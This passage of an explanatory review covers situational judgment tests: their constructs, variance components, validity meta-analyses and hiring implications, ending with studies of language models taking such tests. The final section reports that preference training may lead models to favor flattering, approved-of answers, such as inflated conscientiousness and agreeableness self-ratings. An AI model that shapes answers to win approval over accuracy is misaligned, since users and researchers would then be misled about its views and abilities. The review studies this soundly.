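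In *The importance of distinguishing between constructs and methods when comparing predictors*, Arthur and Villado (2008) argue that researchers often confuse constructs with methods. A construct is an attribute, such as conscientiousness, while a method is a technique for collecting information, such as an interview, a questionnaire or an SJT. Comparisons that mix the two cannot be interpreted. Suppose an SJT about teamwork predicts job performance better than a questionnaire about conscientiousness. The SJT format may be better, or teamwork may matter more in that job. To compare the formats, a researcher would have to use both to measure the same construct.

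On this view, what an SJT measures depends on its content, so the average correlations with ability and personality in the 2007 meta-analysis describe only the tests that developers happened to write.

### What existing tests were built to measure

Christian, Edwards and Bradley (2010), in *Situational judgment tests*, sorted the tests in the research literature by content. They complained that many studies did not report which constructs their SJTs measured. Lievens and Schäpers give the share of tests in each category:

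| Content | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Leadership skills | 37.5% |
| Mixed content | 33.1% |
| Interpersonal skills | 12.5% |
| Personality | 9.6% |
| Teamwork skills | 4.4% |
| Job knowledge and skills | 2.9% |

Half of the tests in the meta-analysis were about leading or dealing with other people, and a third had no single subject. Fewer than one in ten were meant to measure personality. A test's content also seems to matter for how well it predicts performance. Corrected correlations ranged from .06 to .50 (Slaughter, 2013).

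But these categories describe what the tests are about, which may differ from what the scores reflect. Scores on a leadership test could mostly reflect how carefully people read. The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015) makes the stronger claim that SJT items have successfully measured job knowledge, interpersonal and team skills, leadership and personality. It points to the high validities of such tests, but a test can predict performance without measuring the attribute in its title.

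### Low consistency and unclear factors

The items of an SJT tend to correlate weakly with one another. Guenole, Chernyshenko and Weekley, in *On Designing Construct Driven Situational Judgment Tests*, cite a meta-analysis of 56 alpha coefficients from 45,062 people in which the average was .46, even lower than the .57 in the review that Sullivan and colleagues cite.

To test whether mixed content is the reason, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that correlate more with one another than with the rest. A test of leadership and planning, for example, should produce one group for each. Whetzel and McDaniel report that SJTs seldom produce interpretable factors.

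Guenole and his co-authors quote Chan and Schmitt's explanation that developers usually take situations and response options from the job, and doing a job well requires many different attributes. Even a single option can express several of them, as meeting the late colleague does, and then it doesn't clearly belong to any one group.

### Dividing up the variance

Jackson, LoPilato and colleagues (2016) thought factor analysis was the wrong tool because it ignores how SJT items are grouped. In *The Internal Structure of Situational Judgment Tests Reflects Candidate Main Effects*, they instead used generalizability theory, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each part of a test's design.

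The data came from three tests that employers had used to screen applicants: 2,320 for customer service jobs, 989 for graduate jobs in central government and 7,934 for jobs in local government. Every test had 20 situations with four options each, and applicants rated the effectiveness of all 80 options. The developers had written each situation for one of four or five "dimensions", such as leadership or planning and organizing.

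An applicant's score on a rating can be high for several reasons. The applicant may do well in general, do well on that dimension, do well in that particular situation, or do well on that rating for some other reason, including luck. When the test has four dimensions, the variance of the average score is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{general}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dimension}}}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{situation}}}{20} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{80}$$

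Being good in general helps on the whole test, whereas being good at one dimension helps on only a quarter of it, and being good in one situation helps on a twentieth. The effects of these narrower strengths partly cancel out in the total score.

| Source of differences between applicants | One rating, customer service | Total, customer service | Total, central government | Total, local government |
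|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing well in general | 3.2% | 67.4% | 63.2% | 47.7% |
| Dimensions | 1.1% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Situations | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Residual, including chance | 94.0% | 25.1% | 34.0% | 46.1% |

Jackson and his co-authors conclude that reliable differences in SJT scores mostly reflect something like a general judgment factor. This is convincing as a description of total scores, since the result was similar in three large samples. But the general component dominates total scores largely because those scores average many ratings. It explains only 3 percent of the variance in single ratings on the customer service test and 1.25 percent on the local government test, where the situation component explains slightly more (1.30 percent).

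The general component may also not be a single psychological attribute. Marks across ten school subjects have a large general component, which may combine intelligence, hard work and good teaching. In an SJT, anything that helps people throughout the test contributes to this component, including reading ability, careful answering and general knowledge of effective behavior. Jackson and his co-authors acknowledge that it includes whatever the dimensions have in common, and warn against equating it with general intelligence. They suggest checking how much of it disappears after accounting for measures of personality and cognitive ability.

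The results give much less support to the separate dimensions. On the central government test, the scales for "achieving results" and "planning and organising" would rank applicants almost identically without measurement error. Their scores correlated only .31, but their reliabilities were .33 and .32, so the corrected correlation is .31 / √(.33 × .32), or about .95.

This matters if an employer gives applicants feedback on their strengths. When two scores vary about equally, the reliability of the difference between them is

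$$r_{\text{difference}} = \frac{(r_{11} + r_{22})/2 - r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}}$$

where $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are their reliabilities and $r_{12}$ is their correlation. Here it is (.325 − .31) / .69, or about .02. An applicant who heard that they were better at achieving results than at planning would be hearing almost pure chance. Jackson and his co-authors sensibly recommend giving feedback only on overall performance.

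### An analysis in which situations dominate

Friede Westring, Oswald and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Trait and Situational Variance in a Situational Judgment Test*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave 2,747 college students an SJT about three kinds of goals: mastering the material, outperforming others and avoiding looking incompetent. Their statistical model let each answer depend on both a trait and a situation. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, situations explained about 43 percent of the variance on average and traits about 13 percent, ranging from 1 to 23 percent across the three traits.

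Part of the disagreement comes from comparing single answers with total scores. The 2009 percentages are for single answers. If a trait explains 13 percent of each answer and the situation 43 percent, averaging over eight situations leaves the trait's contribution at 13 but reduces the situations' contribution to 43 / 8, or about 5. The trait would then explain more than twice as much of the total as the situations do, though it explains less than a third as much of each answer.

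This can't be the whole explanation, because situations explained less than 2 percent of the variance even in the single ratings that Jackson and his co-authors analyzed. The tests also differed. Jackson's applicants earned points for agreeing with experts, so people with good judgment could do well on every dimension. The three goals in the student test share no such standard. A student who wants to master the material doesn't necessarily want to avoid looking incompetent, so there is little reason to expect a general factor.

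The results also depend on the statistical model. Jackson and his co-authors reanalyzed the student data with five sources of variance instead of two. For single answers, traits now explained 31 percent of the variance and situations almost none. Another 29 percent came from combinations of trait and situation, as when a student pursues mastery in one situation but not in another. Some researchers count such combinations as an effect of the situation, and by that count situations still explain nearly a third of the variance.

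Even the 29 percent is uncertain. The student test had 26 items covering 22 combinations of trait and situation, so at most four combinations had more than one item. The estimate therefore relies on very few items to separate a combination's real effect from the noise in a single answer.

The two models may also treat the same answers differently. Suppose one situation makes a student more willing to ask for help and less willing to hide a mistake. The 2009 type of model can attribute both changes to the situation, because it estimates a separate effect on each answer. The later model tests whether a situation pushes all of a person's answers in the same direction, so opposite changes would tend to cancel out.

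These percentages therefore apply to particular tests under particular models, not to SJTs in general. They also measure a different effect from the one tested in the experiments that removed situation descriptions, because a description that makes an item easier for everyone would raise average scores but produce no situation component in either analysis.

### Tests built to measure a named trait

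Jackson's three tests were built to select employees, so a defender of trait measurement could say that they are not a fair basis for judging whether situational judgment tests can measure traits. Olaru and colleagues' dependability test is a better basis.

The test's 18 situations were based on interviews with five working people about punctuality, laziness and similar topics, and they require little knowledge of any occupation. In one, the test taker must deliver an important report today but will miss the deadline if they follow all the official procedures. Two of the five options are to work into the night and deliver the report by the next morning, and to ignore the procedures and finish the essential parts. Test takers rate how likely they are to do each of the five. Four psychologists had judged how dependable each option was, and a person's score depends on how closely their pattern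 of ratings matches the psychologists' pattern.

With this scoring, the answers fitted a model with a single factor well, and reliability was about .8. Scores correlated with questionnaires as follows:

| Questionnaire | General sample (546 people) | Sales workers (387 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | .46 | .57 |
| Conscientiousness | .33 | .44 |
| Agreeableness | .30 | .40 |

The correlations with dependability are high for an SJT and show that careful design can help. But the test correlated almost as highly with agreeableness as with conscientiousness. This raises a common objection to trait-based SJTs, that scales for supposedly different traits overlap too much to count as separate measures. Here the objection applies at least as much to the questionnaires, since self-described agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated .42 in the first sample and .52 in the second.

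A more serious problem is that much of the SJT score is unrelated to dependability as the other instruments measured it. Olaru and colleagues fitted a model that separated what the SJT shared with a questionnaire and a checklist of past behavior from what was specific to the SJT. In the first sample, the average item loaded .21 on general dependability and .34 on the SJT-specific factor. If all 18 items had these loadings, general dependability would account for about 21 percent of the variance in total scores and the specific factor for about 56 percent. For the sales workers, the figures would be about 35 and 48 percent.

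The specific factor was unrelated to conscientiousness (−.06) and agreeableness (.07) in the first sample. Olaru and colleagues suggest that it could be an implicit trait policy, meaning knowledge of when dependable behavior is effective. This is possible, but the psychologists who supplied the key judged how dependable the options were, not how well they would work. The factor may also partly reflect how carefully people answered, since careless ratings would be far from the psychologists' pattern on every item.

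Scoring alone can also determine whether a test measures a trait well. When Olaru and colleagues took the same answers to the same items but gave people credit for answers that were common in the sample, the single-factor model fitted badly and the correlation with conscientiousness fell from .33 to .08.

The test by Mussel and his co-authors measures five narrow traits, one from each of the Big Five. It remains the best counterexample to the objection about overlap, because its scales hardly correlated with questionnaires for the other traits. Their correlations with the matching questionnaires ranged from .41 for compliance, a part of agreeableness, to .70 for openness to ideas. However, the test achieved its high correlations by giving points for expressing a trait, and a test scored that way loses much of what distinguishes an SJT from a personality questionnaire.

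### A "hot mess" or a problem of design

In a 2016 commentary on Lievens and Motowidlo's proposal, McDaniel, List and Kepes called the construct validity of SJTs a "hot mess". McDaniel had long argued that SJTs are best seen as a method that typically measures several attributes at once, including cognitive ability, conscientiousness and agreeableness. On that view, developers should not expect neat factors, but an SJT can still be useful because job performance is also a mixture of several things.

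Defenders of construct-driven design reply that most developers have not tried to build tests around clearly defined constructs. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Clearly Defined Constructs and Specific Situations Are the Currency of SJTs*, draw on their own work on an integrity test in China. They argue that construct-driven research has progressed well without Lievens and Motowidlo's idea that SJTs measure general domain knowledge. They also think it is too early to dismiss specific situations as unimportant.

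Guenole and his co-authors are more cautious, though the two camps overlap, since Guenole was also one of Jackson's co-authors. They concede that there is "scant evidence" that SJTs can measure constructs effectively, but they had found no study that followed all of their advice. They recommend writing each situation for one construct, producing two or three times as many situations as the test needs, and having five to seven independent judges sort them. They also recommend that each option express a different level of the same behavior. For a test of how well leaders search for information, the options could be not to search, to search within the organization, and to search both inside and outside it.

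That example also shows the main difficulty, which is that almost anyone can see which option looks best when the options range from little searching to a lot. Guenole and his co-authors recognize this and suggest using only three or four options. They also mention letting the options in one situation express different constructs and scoring each construct across situations. This would make the purpose less obvious, but they had not tested it.

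They also recommend adjusting the scoring key where necessary so that scores correlate with an outcome as they should. But if a developer chooses a key because it produces a certain correlation, finding that correlation in the same data is no evidence that the test measures the construct. The developer would need to check the key on new people, preferably against a different outcome.

Given Mussel's results, it is too strong to claim that the format cannot measure a single construct, but anyone who says that a particular SJT does so needs to show it. Guenole and his co-authors propose a good check, which is to build two SJTs for the same construct and see whether they rank people similarly. Freudenstein and his co-authors compared measures of the agreeableness policy, and these did not come close to passing that check.

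## How well the scores predict job performance

An employer can use a test without knowing which attribute it measures, as long as people with higher scores tend to do better work. SJT scores predict job performance on average, but estimates of how well they predict it have fallen as researchers have found more studies.

### The fall from .34 to .26

The first large summary, the 2001 meta-analysis *Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance*, combined 102 correlations from 10,640 people and found an average of .34 after statistical correction. A 2007 meta-analysis by McDaniel and his co-authors combined 118 correlations from 24,756 people and found an average of .26 (.20 before correction). The estimated share of variance in job performance associated with SJT scores fell from about 12 percent to 7 percent.

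The tests themselves had not become worse. The newly found studies were mostly unpublished, and their correlations were lower. If the 2007 collection included all the earlier data, the 14,116 additional people must have had an average correlation of about

$$\frac{(24{,}756 \times .26) - (10{,}640 \times .34)}{14{,}116} = .20$$

This figure is rough, but it shows how different the new studies must have been. Companies have little reason to write up a failed test, and journals have little reason to publish the results, so published studies tend to overstate validity. The 2007 estimate is probably better, though it may still be too high if other studies with weak results were never found.

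The correction from .20 to .26 allows for noise in the performance ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and .60 is a typical reliability for such ratings. Dividing .20 by the square root of .60 gives .26.

A correlation of .26 is easier to judge as a bet. Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance are normally distributed, the chance of getting the better performer is

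$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(.26)}{\pi} = .58$$

A coin toss would give .50. The advantage is small for a single decision, but it adds up for an employer who hires hundreds of people.

### Tests of different skills

Christian and colleagues sorted SJTs by content and found that tests of teamwork and leadership had relatively high correlations with overall job performance. According to the National Research Council, tests of interpersonal skills correlated .25 with technical performance and .21 with interpersonal performance. This result is harder to explain, because a test of how to treat people should predict interpersonal performance better.

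The Council suggests that the outcome measures may need refining at least as much as the tests do. A supervisor who is pleased with someone's work may rate them highly on everything, in which case the two outcomes are barely distinct. It is also possible that the tests mostly reflect something useful in both kinds of work, such as the general component that Jackson and colleagues found in SJT scores.

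Christian and colleagues found that validity was higher when the outcome matched the subject of the test, and that filmed tests tended to predict performance better than written tests of the same skill. Both findings came from a small number of studies.

### Range restriction and the 2022 reanalysis

Range restriction lowers estimates of validity when employers have used the test to hire people, because they can then rate the performance only of fairly high scorers. If the test was the only basis for hiring, the usual correction is

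$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. If $r$ is .20 and $u$ is 1.5, the corrected correlation is .29. The correction can therefore change a test's apparent value a great deal, and it is only as good as the estimate of $u$.

In 2022, four personnel psychologists argued that meta-analysts had been using values of $u$ that were much too large. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the argument for a wider audience in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Researchers can usually calculate $u$ only from predictive studies, in which applicants take the test and the employer later rates those it hired. But about 80 percent of validity studies are concurrent, meaning that current employees take the test. These employees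 were hired by other means, so their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores.

Suppose an employer hires the top tenth of applicants based on an interview. If interview scores are normally distributed, they will be 59 percent less spread out among the people hired than among all applicants. But if the people hired later take a test that correlates .50 with the interview, their test scores will be only 11 percent less spread out than the applicants' would have been. Meta-analysts had in effect been correcting the test scores as if the employer had used the test to choose whom to hire.

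Sackett and his co-authors made no correction where they saw no good basis for one. Their estimates of validity for overall job performance, next to those in a very widely cited 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, include the following:

| Selection method | 1998 | 2022 | Lower end of the 80% credibility interval (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
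| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| SJT, knowledge instruction | – | .26 | .13 |
| SJT, behavioral tendency instruction | – | .26 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire about work | – | .25 | .25 |
| General conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 |
| General agreeableness questionnaire | – | .10 | −.08 |

The value for SJTs is the same as in 2007. The 2007 estimate evidently included no correction for range restriction, since correcting for noise in the ratings is enough to explain the whole increase from .20 to .26. The gap between SJTs and ability tests therefore narrowed without any new evidence about SJTs.

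Sackett and colleagues also report two later updates. A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century found a validity of only .23 for cognitive ability, perhaps because fewer jobs are in manufacturing and more depend on teamwork. The estimate for assessment centers rose from .29 to .33 because ratings of managers turned out to be noisier than was assumed in the original correction. The first update does not yet show that SJTs now predict better than ability tests, because the .23 comes only from recent studies and the .26 for SJTs is not limited to them.

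The methods at the top of the table are closely tied to a particular job, and Sackett and his co-authors take this as support for sampling what people will do at work instead of measuring general attributes. SJTs began as an inexpensive way to take such samples. Their lower average makes sense if choosing an action on paper captures only part of carrying it out. However, the credibility intervals overlap so much that a good SJT could easily predict performance better than a poor interview.

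Oh, Le and Roth, who criticize the reanalysis, have identified conditions under which range restriction matters in concurrent studies too. Sackett and his co-authors agree that such conditions exist but consider them rare. They calculate that the effect becomes meaningful when the new test correlates above about .70 with whatever the employer originally used to select applicants and the employer hired no more than a tenth of them. They think it implausible that the average study met these conditions. The disagreement is hard to settle because employers often rely partly on a manager's impressions and leave no record from which to calculate the correlation.

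If the critics are right about SJT studies, the .26 estimate is too low. It could also be too high for real hiring, because current employees who take a test for research have less reason to fake than applicants do, and many meta-analyses do not separate the two groups.

### What an SJT adds to other information

The incremental validity of an SJT is how much it improves the prediction of job performance when added to measures an employer already uses, such as an ability test and a personality questionnaire. McDaniel and his co-authors calculated it in 2007 using multiple correlation, which is the correlation between performance and the best weighted combination of several measures. The multiple correlation was .29 for ability and the Big Five together, and adding an SJT raised it to .30 or .31. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variance in performance explained, which rose by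 about 1 percentage point, from 8.4 percent to 9.0 or 9.6 percent.

The part of the SJT score that is unrelated to ability and the Big Five correlates with performance at between .08 and .11, which is the square root of the gain in explained variance. Yet this part makes up roughly three quarters of the variance in SJT scores. About half of it is noise, but even the stable half seems to predict performance rather weakly. Most of what makes an SJT useful to an employer apparently overlaps with ability and personality.

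SJTs could still measure knowledge. If intelligent and agreeable people learn more about what works, holding ability and agreeableness constant also removes some of that knowledge. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that SJTs capture a large body of useful knowledge that has little to do with either trait.

The size of the gain also depends on how well the other measures predict. With only an ability test and an SJT, the extra variance that the SJT explains is

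$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_S - r_A\,r_{AS})^2}{1 - r_{AS}^2}$$

where $r_S$ and $r_A$ are the validities of the SJT and the ability test and $r_{AS}$ is the correlation between them. Taking .26 for $r_S$ and the 2007 average of .32 for $r_{AS}$, the SJT adds 1.0 percent if the validity of ability is .51, as in the 1998 review. It adds 2.9 percent if that validity is .31 and 3.9 percent if it is .23. These are rough figures, because the correlations come from different collections of studies and the sum leaves out personality. But they suggest that SJTs looked nearly redundant partly because psychologists had overestimated ability tests.

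According to the National Research Council, the gains in actual studies are often modest and depend on the type of SJT, the outcome and the other measures in use. The council still considers them consistent enough to be worth having when an organization selects from very large numbers of applicants.

Another reason for employers to consider SJTs is that the average scores of White and Black test takers differ less on them than on ability tests. In the data that Sackett and his co-authors collected, the difference was .79 standard deviations on ability tests and .34 to .39 on SJTs. Relying heavily on ability tests therefore leads employers to reject a larger share of Black applicants. Sackett and his co-authors calculated how the validity of a combination of six methods, including an SJT and an ability test, would change if an employer gave the ability test no weight. It would fall from .66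 to .46 under the older estimates, but only from .61 to .56 under the revised ones. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, likewise conclude that leaving out ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all. They add that employers must still accept some loss of validity to bring the hiring rates of the two groups close together.

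### Medical students and doctors

Medical schools and hospitals mostly use SJTs to assess how applicants will deal with people. *Situational judgement test validity for selection* (Webster, Paton and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 studies of medical selection, each with at least one outcome that involved someone else judging interpersonal functioning. The 26 studies that reported correlations covered 50 outcomes, and the average correlation between SJT scores and these outcomes was .32 (95 percent confidence interval .26 to .39).

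This figure is higher than the .26 for jobs in general, but the two aren't comparable. Only some of the 50 correlations included statistical corrections, and those were .13 higher on average after Webster and her co-authors allowed for other differences between the studies. Many of the outcomes also weren't measures of job performance. Four of the higher correlations, from .52 to .58, were with interviews or selection-center exercises, which are themselves used to select doctors.

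The individual correlations ranged from .04 to .72, and chance explained very little of the variation. Most clearly, correlations were .23 higher for SJTs given to qualified doctors applying for further training than for SJTs given to people applying to medical school. Job-specific knowledge could explain this, since doctors have had time to learn it and a test for doctors can ask about it. Alternatively, supervisors may give more accurate ratings than tutors because they see much more of a working doctor than tutors see of a student. Webster and her co-authors warn against concluding that SJTs work badly for school leavers.

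Webster and her co-authors report that in Lievens and Sackett's long-term study of Belgian medical students, SJT scores at admission correlated .22 with later internship performance. The scores predicted both internship and job performance beyond what cognitive measures predicted, so the SJT probably did not measure only intelligence.

Lievens and Sackett also tested whether applicants who know how to treat people go on to treat patients and colleagues better as interns, and then as doctors. The statistical analysis supported this sequence, which is some of the best evidence that knowledge of effective behavior at about 18 has lasting practical value. But the same pattern could arise if considerate applicants choose the considerate responses and remain considerate as interns and doctors. Controlling for cognitive ability does not rule that out. Separating the two explanations would require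 a good measure of agreeableness at admission, preferably from people who knew the applicants.

### What prediction shows about the construct

Average validity is .26 for both "should" and "would" questions, even though "would" questions make scores reflect personality more and ability less. In the few studies that gave the same items with both instructions, the averages were .26 and .12, but the lower average came from only 290 people, so chance could account for much of the gap. In the far larger experiment with medical college candidates, *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, the two instructions predicted equally well.

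The two versions may measure different attributes even though they predict performance equally well, because good performance has many causes and a test can predict it by reflecting any of them. An employee may calm an angry customer because she knows how or because she is patient by nature, and her supervisor will give her the same rating either way.

A researcher could learn more by giving both versions to the same people and using both scores to predict performance. If each version has a validity of $r$ and they correlate $c$ with one another, their multiple correlation with performance is

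$$R = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + c}}$$

If each version correlates with job performance at $r$ = .26, two uncorrelated versions would together reach .37, while two versions that correlate .60 with each other would reach only .29. A large gain from combining versions would show that they predict performance for largely different reasons, or that combining them had averaged out some noise. The researcher could check the noise explanation by giving a separate group the same version twice.

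General personality questionnaires predict job performance at .21 for conscientiousness and only .10 for agreeableness, so an SJT that was just a noisy measure of agreeableness would be unlikely to reach the .26 found for SJTs. But conscientiousness questionnaires that ask specifically about behavior at work have an average validity of .25, almost the same as SJTs. Some of the SJTs' advantage over general questionnaires may therefore come from asking about work rather than from measuring knowledge.

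The kind of outcome a test predicts best should be more revealing, because a test of disposition should predict typical performance better than maximal performance, and a test of knowledge should do the reverse. Webster and colleagues compared how well the tests predicted one-off assessments, such as clinical examinations and simulations, with how well they predicted ratings of work over a longer period. The correlations differed by only .02 (confidence interval −.08 to .13). This supports neither account, but the interval allows for a moderate difference, and the studies also varied in many other ways.

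### Why some tests fail

Some SJTs do not predict performance at all, even when their developers have followed the usual advice. In *Why Some Situational Judgment Tests Fail To Predict Job Performance*, Whetzel and Reeder (2016) treat this as a problem partly with test design and partly with how the evidence is gathered. They explain it mostly in terms of implicit trait policies and general domain knowledge.

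A study can miss a valid test's correlation with job performance because its sample is too small. If the true correlation with supervisors' ratings is .20, a study of 100 employees will find a statistically significant result only about half the time. Unreliable ratings make the correlation harder to detect because they lower it. Sackett and his colleagues cite average reliabilities of .46 for ratings of managers, for whom many SJTs are designed, and .61 for ratings of other employees. A test with a corrected validity of .26 would correlate about .18 with ratings of managers and .20 with ratings of other employees.

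Other tests really are poor predictors. The credibility interval for SJTs with knowledge instructions implies that about one in ten has a true validity below .13. One likely reason is that their best responses are too obvious. If so, the few remaining differences in scores may mostly reflect carelessness.

A test can also reward a belief that is wrong for the job. Suppose a company hires call center staff using an SJT that gives credit for patient, considerate ways of handling customers, but its supervisors care mainly about how quickly each call ends. People with a strong policy for agreeableness would get high scores and, possibly, mediocre ratings. The experts who wrote the scoring key might be right about what customers need, but a study comparing scores with ratings would still find little or no validity. An employer could check for this in advance by having the supervisors who rate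 performance take the test, to see whether they agree with the key.

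## What language models' answers show about their knowledge

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further to give helpful answers. To give a model a situational judgment test, researchers paste the instruction, situation and response options into a chat and record which options it picks. They often repeat this several times because the model's answer can change.

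### Scores on tests with an expert key

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots on a German SJT about teamwork. In each of its 12 situations, the chatbots had to pick the best and worst of four actions. The answer key came from 109 experienced team-development consultants. Each correct choice earned a point, and each choice that confused the best action with the worst lost one, so scores could range from −24 to 24 and guessing would average zero. The human comparison group was 276 people who took the test while applying to become pilots.

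| Test taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 |

Over ten attempts, Claude averaged about 1.6 human standard deviations above the applicants, who presumably tried hard because they wanted to be selected. The chatbots also rated how effective every action was, and their ratings correlated between .78 and .87 with the experts'. This correlation is the same kind of knowledge score Carla and David received in the billing example. These chatbots date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them with stronger ones.

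Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for the people in the tests' original validation studies. Two of the tests are about what someone in a story is feeling. The other three, which work like SJTs, are about how to deal with emotions.

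| Test and question | Six models | Original human sample | Later online sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management: which action would be most effective? | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| Geneva test, own emotions: what would you think? | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Geneva test, other people's emotions: what would you do? | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The last column comes from an online sample of adults in the United States and Britain whom Schlegel and her co-authors recruited for another part of their study. On the first test, the models lead the original sample of Australian students by 26 points but the online sample by only 9. The online sample took a shorter version, so the second comparison is rough, but the size of the lead clearly depends on which people the models are compared with. The significance tests also treated 60 runs of six models as 60 separate test takers, which makes the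 results look more certain than they are.

In April 2026, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues gave free versions of six chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a practice SJT paper for UK doctors applying for specialty training (*Artificial Professionalism*, 2026). The chatbots scored between 59 and 71 percent. On average, they earned 80 percent of the marks for picking the three best actions from a list, but only 57 percent for ranking actions from best to worst. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models reason much less reliably when they have to rank.

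The scoring is a simpler explanation. An action earned a mark only in its exact place, so if the right order is A, B, C, D, E, the answer B, C, D, E, A earns nothing, although B, C, D and E are in the right order. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Situational Judgement Test* (Borchert, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) used a similar test that gives partial marks for near misses. On that test, an early ChatGPT did better at ranking actions (80 percent) than at picking three (65 percent).

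Neither medical study had human scores for comparison. But Ahmed and his co-authors cite a study in which GPT-4 scored in the 92nd percentile of applicants on a US test of professional readiness for medicine. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 answered 39 of 40 questions correctly, while users of the question bank averaged 64 percent.

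Choosing a response from a list is easier than working out what to do. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts judged written answers to executive decision tasks from six models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and the models fell short of expert judgment. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) also reports that models' abilities are uneven across perceiving emotions, reasoning about them and interacting with people. High SJT scores are therefore evidence that models can recognize effective behavior, which is a narrower ability than working it out unaided.

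### The average opinion of many people

Text contains many judgments about what works. On discussion sites, people describe quarrels with colleagues and others tell them what to do, and management books explain how to handle a missed deadline. A model that learns from such text could pick up something like the average opinion, which scores very well on situational judgment tests.

Suppose that any two people's ratings of the same actions correlate $\rho$. The average of $n$ people's ratings then correlates with the average of a very large group at

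$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

If $\rho$ is .40, one person's ratings correlate .63 with the large group's average, but the average of 20 people's ratings correlates .96 with it because individual mistakes cancel out. If experts and the public broadly agree, a model that reproduced the public's average view would score higher than most individuals on an expert key, even if it had no better insight than the public into any particular situation.

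The chatbots' effectiveness ratings suggest that the models share a view of teamwork that mostly, but not always, matches the experts'. Their ratings correlated .90 with one another on average but only .81 with the experts'. Some of the agreement among the chatbots may arise because several of them used versions of GPT-4. Still, all five missed the best action in one situation on each of their ten attempts, although 59 percent of the pilot applicants found it.

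Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even closer agreement. They took 3,000 situations from Reddit posts asking for advice and wrote actions that each expressed one of ten basic values, such as achievement or benevolence. They then counted how often ten models chose each value. Every pair of models had almost the same profile, with correlations of at least .99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98. Part of this difference is noise, because each person's profile came from only about 107 answers, while most models' profiles came from 15,000 questions. But the 47 people's average profile correlated .99 with the models', as one would expect if models approximate an average opinion.

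### Published items and keys

A model could also score well because the test was in its training data. Developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many SJTs and some of their scoring keys.

Memorized keys can't easily explain the results for the German teamwork test, because its items are public but researchers have to request the key. The practice paper that Borchert and her colleagues gave ChatGPT came out in 2023, after the model's stated training cutoff in 2021, and ChatGPT still earned 76 percent of the marks. The paper that Ahmed and his co-authors used had been online with its key since 2023, yet newer models earned only about two thirds of the marks. The models may have memorized parts of it, which Ahmed and his co-authors did not test, but they evidently could not reproduce the key.

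The emotional intelligence tests also provide a rough check on whether the models memorized the answers. Anyone can download the items of the Situational Test of Emotion Management, while copyright protects the items about regulating one's own emotions. The models did better on the protected items, and their lead over the original human samples was slightly larger there too (30 points, compared with 26). This is weak evidence against memorization, because the tests differ in other ways.

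Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new scenarios with response options and correct answers, which requires more than remembering an existing test. Human raters judged 88 percent of the scenarios clearly different from every original. When 467 people took an original test and its new counterpart, the two scores correlated .46 on average, which is respectable for such noisy tests. However, people got 93 percent of the new emotion management items right, compared with 69 percent of the original short form. ChatGPT-4 could produce situations with a sensible best response, but that response was often too obvious to separate good test takers from poor ones.

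### Answers that people approve of

After a model learns from text, developers train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer. If people prefer considerate and responsible answers, the model may learn to favor such options whether or not they work best.

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 answered a personality questionnaire and scored 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness (the human average was 3.55), 4.27 for agreeableness (3.66) and 2.11 for neuroticism (3.04). All three differences are in the flattering direction, as one would expect, while extraversion, which is less clearly admirable, was about the same (3.10 and 3.18). But the text that models learn from may already favor such answers. Researchers would have to give the same questions to a model before and after its later training to find out what that training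 adds.

A preference for prosocial options could account for much of a high SJT score. In the Team Role Test that Motowidlo and colleagues studied, the options' prosociality correlated .75 with their effectiveness. A model that rated those options only by how prosocial they were would therefore get a knowledge score of .75, not far below the .78 to .87 that chatbots reached on the German test.

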